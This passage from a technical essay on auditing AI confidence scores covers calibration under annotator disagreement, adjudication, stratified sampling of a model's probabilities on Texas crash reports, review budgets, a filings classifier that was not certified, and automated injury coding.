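The second judge accepts 88% of the answers. If the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the judge would still accept 84.5%, a drop of only 3.5 points, so a small mistake in estimating $s$ or $a$ can look like a large change in the model. The third judge has the same agreement, but its acceptance rate would fall by 6.8 points.

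This problem gets worse for high-confidence outputs. Where the model is 99% accurate, a judge that accepts everything agrees 99% of the time. A judge with the same rates as the human reviewer above would agree only 97.8% of the time, even though it catches 80% of the errors. Calibrating the second judge would still take more than three times as many human labels as a direct audit.

Some studies of label errors also use a language model as the final judge. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) flagged benchmark questions where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the answer key. GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys to be wrong. If strong models share a misconception, this method could flag a correct key as an error and then confirm the mistake.

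### When competent people disagree

So far, every output has been either correct or wrong. But if 70 out of 100 careful people say a post is hateful and 30 say it isn't, it is less clear how confident a model should be in the label "hateful".

The usual practice is to treat the majority's answer as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this makes calibration meaningless for such cases. They used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each answered by 100 people, and imagined a perfect predictor of human opinion. If 70 people chose an answer, its confidence would be 0.70. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%. Its ECE is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. (The data set favours questions on which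 people had already disagreed, so the figure would be lower for typical questions.)

One proposed alternative to expected calibration error (ECE) compares the model's probabilities with the full spread of human answers to each question. Temperature scaling helped much less by this measure than by ECE. It cut the ordinary model's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the average distance from the human answers only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1.

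In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure expected calibration error (ECE) against the answer of a randomly chosen annotator instead of the majority label. In an artificial example where annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, temperature scaling with majority labels lowered the ordinary ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE measured against random annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority labels hid the disagreement, so the method raised the model's confidence when it should have lowered it.

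One opinion per case can be enough to fix this. Tao and colleagues found that, for temperature scaling, one randomly chosen annotator's label per case worked as well as the full distribution of labels. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on each of 100 similar posts. One label per post gives about 70 labels for the popular answer, which is the right target. Taking a majority vote of many people on each post gives 100.

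If 70% of people would agree with a label, the right score is 0.70 when it means the chance that a randomly chosen person would agree, and near 1 when it means the chance that a large majority would. Both are legitimate targets, suited to different uses. For injury codes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats its expert panel's decision as the true code, so a score should predict that decision. A company that wants to know how many users will object to a post needs a score that reflects how opinion is divided.

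An operator has to choose the number of reviewers before the audit, because it changes the result. On posts that split people 70 to 30, one reviewer would agree with the popular label 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a majority of five 84%. A score of 0.80 would look overconfident with three reviewers and underconfident with five.

Current scores may not reflect human disagreement at all. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' confidence about the politeness of 498 requests with how much five annotators had disagreed about them. No correlation was stronger than 0.14, and the only statistically significant ones were positive, meaning the models were slightly more confident where people disagreed more.

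### Adjudication by a second reviewer

Having a second, more expert reviewer settle each dispute between the first reviewer and the model takes less work than measuring $s$ and $a$. The example of 10,000 outputs has 278 disputes. An adjudicator who makes no mistakes would restore the 198 correct outputs and confirm the 80 errors. The recorded accuracy would then be 99.2%, much closer to the true 99% than the original 97.2%.

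The remaining difference comes from the 20 wrong outputs that the first reviewer passed, which never reach the adjudicator. Adjudicating only disputes therefore makes the model look slightly better than it is. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of the 9,722 outputs that the first reviewer passed could help correct this, but a sample of 100 would include none of the 20 wrong ones 81% of the time.

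Adjudicating disputes is still a good use of time in a small audit. In the audit of 200 outputs, only 14 would need a second look, which could show whether about four or about ten of the rejections were mistakes. The second look should also be blind.

Some disputes come from unclear instructions rather than carelessness. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which a senior expert decides each disputed case, and patterns in the disputes lead to changes in the labelling rules. Where experts understand the rules and still disagree, a larger group decides. The group's decision supplies a label but doesn't resolve the disagreement, so an operator who wants scores to reflect the spread of opinion should keep the individual votes.

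The choice of adjudicator can also change the answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts and fact checkers resolved disagreements about errors in AI-generated medical text, and the two groups produced different reference labels. This may be because the medical experts drew on clinical experience, while the fact checkers relied more on published sources.

That study dropped cases on which the adjudicators disagreed, which can make a model look more accurate if those cases are also harder for the model. An operator can instead keep them and report identification bounds, as for unreviewed outputs. In Guo's check of 200 images from ImageNet-A, the annotator found 14 wrong labels and could not decide on 60. If the annotator's other judgments were correct, between 7% and 37% of the labels were wrong.

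## Audits of confidence scores on operational records

Unlike a benchmark, an organisation's own records contain the mix of cases it really handles, but the right answers are often missing or unreliable.

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had people check a model's confidence scores on police reports of road crashes in Texas. For each crash, an officer fills in a form with fixed codes and writes a short account of what happened. The account often mentions things the codes leave out, such as a driver having a seizure or looking at a phone. Texas collects about 558,000 usable accounts a year, too many for staff to read.

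The researchers used Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026. It takes a document and a list of questions and returns a probability for each possible answer, but writes no text. They asked it 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, which cost about $30 in total. The audit covers the 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account says a driver fell asleep. Jev's developer says it trained the model to give accurate probabilities but has published no calibration figures.

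Jev's number is the probability of a "yes". A probability of 0.02 is therefore a "no" with a confidence score of 0.98.

### Sampling every band of the scores

On every question, fewer than 3% of accounts had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. A simple random sample of 400 accounts would have included at most a dozen of these per question, and almost all the rest would have been obvious "no" cases.

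Rafe and Das therefore divided each question's probabilities into five bands: below 0.05, 0.05 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.95, and 0.95 or above. They aimed for 30 labels in each of the two outer bands and 40 in each of the others. From a random sample of 150,000 of the accounts, they repeatedly picked the account that would help fill the most bands, which gave them 640 candidates. They withheld 137 that might still contain personal details and used the first 400 of the rest.

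For each account, reviewers answered every question to which Jev had given a probability of at least 0.05, plus three chosen at random from those below 0.05. The three random questions are the only check on Jev's most confident "no" answers.

The three reviewers were a crash-data practitioner, a transport safety researcher and a non-specialist. They saw the account and the same written criteria as Jev, but not Jev's probabilities, the official codes or each other's answers. They had to label what the account states, not what probably happened. The panel included a non-specialist because experts might fill in what the officer had left out, and might agree with each other in doing so.

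At least two reviewers answered each question, taking a median of 7.4 seconds. They agreed 99% of the time, partly because most answers were clearly "no". Of 2,465 account-question pairs, 49 had no agreed answer, leaving 2,416 usable judgments.

The sample contains far too many middling scores, so the researchers weighted each judgment. If Jev gave an account a probability below 0.05 on 15 questions and the reviewers answered only three of them, each answer counts five times. The researchers then scaled the weights so that each band's total matched its number of accounts among the 150,000. The largest weight was 189 times the smallest, and weights this uneven lose about half the information in the sample.

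Unlike in the stratified audits described earlier, nobody can calculate an account's chance of being selected, so the weights work only if the selected accounts are typical of their bands.

### Too little confidence at the extremes

Jev was good at telling "yes" from "no". It flagged an account when it gave "yes" a probability above 0.5. Its flags were right 90% of the time, and it flagged 91.5% of the accounts it should have. But its probabilities for "yes" averaged 4.8%, while the true rate was 2.7%, so adding them up to estimate the number of "yes" cases would give a total about 80% too high.

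This looks like overconfidence, but most of it comes from too little confidence in "no" answers. Rafe and Das fitted a curve relating Jev's probability $p$ to the true rate of "yes":

$$\text{logit}(\text{true rate}) = -0.82 + 1.63 \cdot \text{logit}(p)$$

A slope above 1 means that the true rates are more extreme than the scores. The curve gives these values:

| Jev's probability of "yes" | True rate of "yes" on the fitted curve |
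|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% |

By this curve, a "no" with a confidence of 0.95 is right 99.6% of the time, and a "yes" with a confidence of 0.99 is right 99.9% of the time. Only "yes" answers with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.79 are overconfident. Confident "no" answers vastly outnumber all others, so a small excess in each of them adds up to a large overcount. (The curve pools all 16 questions, so it can hide confident errors on any one of them.)

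Most models are overconfident on benchmarks, but Jev is underconfident. This fits the hard-easy effect, since it is usually easy to tell whether a short text states something.

Some of the excess arises because Jev reports scores to two decimal places and never gave a zero in 2.4 million answers, so its lowest score is 0.01. The reviewers' labels suggest that about 0.2% of accounts mention a pregnancy. Even if Jev gave every account its lowest score, the average score would be 0.8 percentage points too high. Rafe and Das prove that whenever something is rarer than the lowest possible score, the ECE is at least the difference between its frequency and that score. This limit would go unnoticed on a benchmark where half the answers are "yes".

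Recalibration with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069 on accounts that the researchers had not used to fit the map. Eleven questions had at least 20 "yes" labels, enough to fit a separate Platt map for each, and these maps improved the scores for ten of the questions. The labelling took each reviewer about 3.4 hours.

The researchers also gave the 400 accounts to two general-purpose models and asked them to state probabilities. Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Jev, with an F1 score of 0.97 against 0.91, but its ECE was slightly worse, at 0.028. GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 score of 0.89 was not clearly different from Jev's, and its ECE was only 0.003. An agency that switched to the most accurate model would still have had to recalibrate it. The comparison was not controlled, because only the general-purpose models could reason at length before answering.

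### Why an accuracy target implied no review

A common way to decide how much to review is to set a maximum error rate, such as 5%, and accept as many outputs without review as that limit allows. This doesn't work when "yes" is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 accounts mention a phone. A program that always answers "no" is wrong only 1% of the time, so it meets the target without any review even though it misses all 100 accounts.

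Nine of Jev's questions correspond to official codes. With every answer accepted, Jev's error rate against those codes was between 0.33% and 2.08%, so a 5% error target would have required no review on any of the nine. Yet on one of them, whether someone was not wearing a seat belt, only 21% of Jev's flags matched the official code.

Canadian hospital data show a similar effect. In *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to code injury reports from emergency departments. The network identified the type of vehicle with 98.8% accuracy when the test included cases with an empty or "unknown" code, and 84.9% without them. This is probably because most injuries involve no vehicle, which makes the empty code an easy right answer.

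### The review budget over flagged records

Rafe and Das propose a different target. They ask what share of the flagged accounts people have to read so that at least 90% of the flags accepted without reading are right. To find out, they sort the flags by probability and accept them from the top down for as long as the accepted group meets the target. The remaining share is the review budget:

$$H(\pi^*) = 1 - \max\{\,c(t) : \pi(t) \ge \pi^*\,\}$$

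Here $\pi^*$ is the target, $c(t)$ is the share of flags with a probability of at least $t$, and $\pi(t)$ is the share of those flags that are correct.

Take an invented set of 100 flags:

| Probability | Flags | Right | Right among all flags down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| 0.85 | 30 | 24 | 89% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 12 | 74% |

The operator can accept the first 40 but not the first 70, so the budget is 60%. The operator can't accept only some of the flags at 0.85, because a threshold cannot separate flags with the same score.

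Choosing the best threshold and measuring its results on the same labels would make the budget look too small. Rafe and Das therefore chose the threshold on half of the accounts and measured the results on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. These are the results for five of the questions, with annual workloads calculated from the share of accounts that Jev flagged:

| Question | "Yes" labels | Flags that were right | Flags to read | Flags to read per year |
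|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 25 | 88% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Seat belt not worn | 5 | 29% | 64% | 2,100 |
| Intentional crash | 5 | 33% | 68% | 1,400 |
| Wrong-way driving | 21 | 42% | 72% | 5,700 |
| Vehicle defect | 32 | 96% | 0% | 0 |

The three large budgets are for questions where most flags were wrong. If 42% of wrong-way flags are correct, an operator can accept at most 47% of them (0.42/0.90) and still meet the 90% target, so people have to read at least 53% even if the scores rank the flags perfectly. Jev's imperfect ranking raised this to 72%.

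By the same calculation, people would have to read at least 68% of the seat-belt flags to meet the target, so the estimate of 64% is too low. That estimate is rough because it is an average over random splits of a sample with only five "yes" labels.

The budget for all 16 questions together was only 0.8%, because 90% of all flags were already right. If an agency applied this figure to every question, most of the seat belt flags it accepted would be wrong. Even the overall target might not be met, because the accepted flags were 90.6% right but the lower confidence limit was 84.4%.

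The budget also excludes anything Jev did not flag. The budget for vehicle defects is zero, yet Jev missed 46% of the accounts that described such a defect. Lowering the flagging threshold did not improve the results.

### Human labels compared with official codes

If the agency had checked Jev against the official codes instead of using human reviewers, it would have concluded that people must read every flag to reach 90% on eight of the nine questions that have official codes. For alcohol, that would mean reading about 20,000 flags a year instead of 1,000.

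The main reason is that officers often leave out a code for something they wrote in the account. In 102 of the judgments, Jev had flagged something missing from the codes. Reviewers confirmed 59% of these flags (95% interval: 47% to 70%). When the official code agreed with Jev, they confirmed 99% of its flags.

The confirmation rate was 77% on questions where Jev was accurate and 24% on questions where it was weak, so an agency cannot settle disagreements with a rule that always favours the model or always favours the codes.

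The choice of reference greatly changed measured agreement but barely changed the ECE. For drug use, Cohen's kappa (which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance) was 0.48 against the official codes and 0.96 against the reviewers' labels, while the ECE was 0.020 against the codes and 0.023 against the labels. Jev's average probability for drug use was 2.5%, but the true rate was about 0.5% by the official codes and 0.4% by the reviewers' labels. The ECE mostly reflects this gap, which comes from the huge number of accounts with low scores, so it is a poor measure of whether the flags are right.

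Recalibrated scores also let the agency estimate how many crashes the codes miss. Each year, 732 injury or fatal crashes have a code for phone use. Adding up the recalibrated probabilities for crashes without that code gives another 1,334. This estimate is credible because reviewers confirmed 90% of the phone flags that had no matching code. The same method adds 1,049 crashes for seat belts, but reviewers confirmed only 15% of the corresponding flags, and the seat belt question had too few "yes" labels for its own recalibration map.

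Seat belts also show a limit of the reviewers' labels. The official codes recorded someone without a seat belt in 2,494 of the 150,000 crashes, and Jev had flagged only 187 of those. Officers often tick the box without mentioning the belt in their account. The reviewers could judge whether Jev had read the account correctly, but not whether everyone in the car was wearing a belt.

### Excluded judgments and other limits

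All these accuracy figures exclude the 49 pairs without an agreed answer. Most of these were also uncertain cases for Jev, which gave 39 of them probabilities between 0.3 and 0.95, so leaving them out removes some of the hardest cases. When Rafe and Das counted all 49 as errors, the F1 score fell from 0.908 to 0.875. The overall review budget rose from 0% to 6.9%, using the same labels to choose and test the threshold. Jev still does well overall under this assumption.

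The small number of "yes" labels on some questions and uncertainty about how long the results will hold are more serious problems. The study covers one state and one version of a commercial model that its developer can change or withdraw. A map fitted where 2.7% of answers are "yes" can be wrong where the rate is different. Even within Texas, the records changed during the study period. The share of crashes with no written account fell from 8.2% in 2017 to zero in 2025.

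The reviewers worked blind, but staff who read only flagged accounts would know that Jev had marked them "yes" and might agree too readily. The 90% target applies only to flags that staff accept without reading the accounts, so the quality of the final data also depends on how well staff judge the rest.

### Company filings and a certificate that was not issued

A test can produce good results and still be too small to justify accepting outputs automatically. In *VERA-8B*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a language model to read US companies' financial filings and flag signs of accounting trouble, quoting the evidence for each. The system handles a filing automatically if its uncertainty test leaves only one possible answer and software confirms that any quoted evidence meets the rules. Of 310 test filings, it handled 258 (83.2%) automatically and sent 52 to a person.

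The system was wrong on five of the 258 filings, an error rate of 1.94%. It was right about all 182 filings it automatically cleared, so the five errors must be among the 76 it automatically flagged. The error rate for automatic flags was therefore 6.6%, more than three times the overall rate.

Liu and Chen had also set a stricter condition for certifying the system. They used a separate calibration set of 99 filings to calculate a statistical upper limit on the rate of wrongly accepted outputs, and that limit had to be low enough. It was too high, so they did not certify the system.

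A set of 99 filings is very small for this purpose. Even if the system had handled all of them automatically without a mistake, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on its error rate at 3%. For automatic flags alone, which made up about a quarter of the test filings, the limit would have been about 12%.

The 1.94% calls for caution for two further reasons. First, the labels came mostly from a software rulebook that defines what counts as evidence, and people settled only unresolved conflicts. The same rulebook was also used to train the model and grade its answers, so the test measures how well the model follows the rulebook. An auditor might judge some of the filings differently. The Texas reviewers also used the model's criteria, but they read each account and reached their own answers.

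Second, about 30% of the test filings contained evidence of a risk, a share that depended on how the researchers built the dataset. If the real share were 3% and the system handled each type of filing as it did in the test, 1,000 filings would include 30 with a risk and 970 without one. The system would automatically flag about 23 of the 30 and about 22 of the 970, so nearly half of its automatic flags would be wrong.

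### Injury coding in routine use

Injury coding has the longest record of sending only low-confidence cases to people. Marucci-Wellman, Corns and Lehto (2017), in *Classifying injury narratives of large administrative databases for surveillance*, tested four algorithms on workers' compensation claims. When people coded the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence and the best single algorithm coded the rest, the combined data had a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of 0.89, so about 11% of codes were wrong.

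If the codes assigned by people count as correct, all the errors are in the 70% of cases that the algorithm coded, and about one in six of those is wrong. When the researchers accepted a code only if three models agreed on it, the overall figure rose to 0.93, but 41% of cases were left for people to code. By the same calculation, about one in eight of the accepted codes was still wrong.

People make many errors on this task too. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how three experts in different regions coded each of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes, and the national office settled their disagreements. On average, two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time. Compared with the final codes, the Bureau's ordinary manual process got 52% of the "event" codes (e.g. a fall or a collision) right, while a new neural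 network got 70% right. Across all six types of code, the network made an average of 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

Sending a low-confidence case to a person does not always improve it. If people get about half of the event codes right, a code that the software assigned with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6 may be the better choice. The Bureau therefore compares both the software and the human coders with the experts when it chooses a threshold.

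Manual codes can also distort an evaluation. Mukhi and colleagues reviewed cases where their network's codes differed from the existing ones and found that some coders had classed injuries at the entrance of a building as indoors and others as outdoors. They checked only a sample of these cases, so they could have missed errors that the network had learned from the coders.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows how much the share of accepted codes can change:

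| Type of code | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 90% | 65% | 83% | 89% |
| Nature of injury | 94% | 73% | 95% | 72% |
| Body part | 91% | 70% | 95% | 82% |
| Event | 73% | 66% | 93% | 81% |

The drop in 2020 came largely from the decision to code all COVID-19 cases by hand. In 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new version of its injury classification. It expected automatic coding to fall because some of the old training data did not convert cleanly to the new codes. The share coded automatically fell for all three types of injury code in the table but rose for occupation, which uses a separate classification. That pattern supports the Bureau's explanation, although other things may have changed as well.

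The falling share does not measure how many of the codes still accepted are wrong. The experts' 1,000 cases come from the 2011 survey and have injury codes from the old classification, so measuring accuracy under the new one requires a fresh sample.
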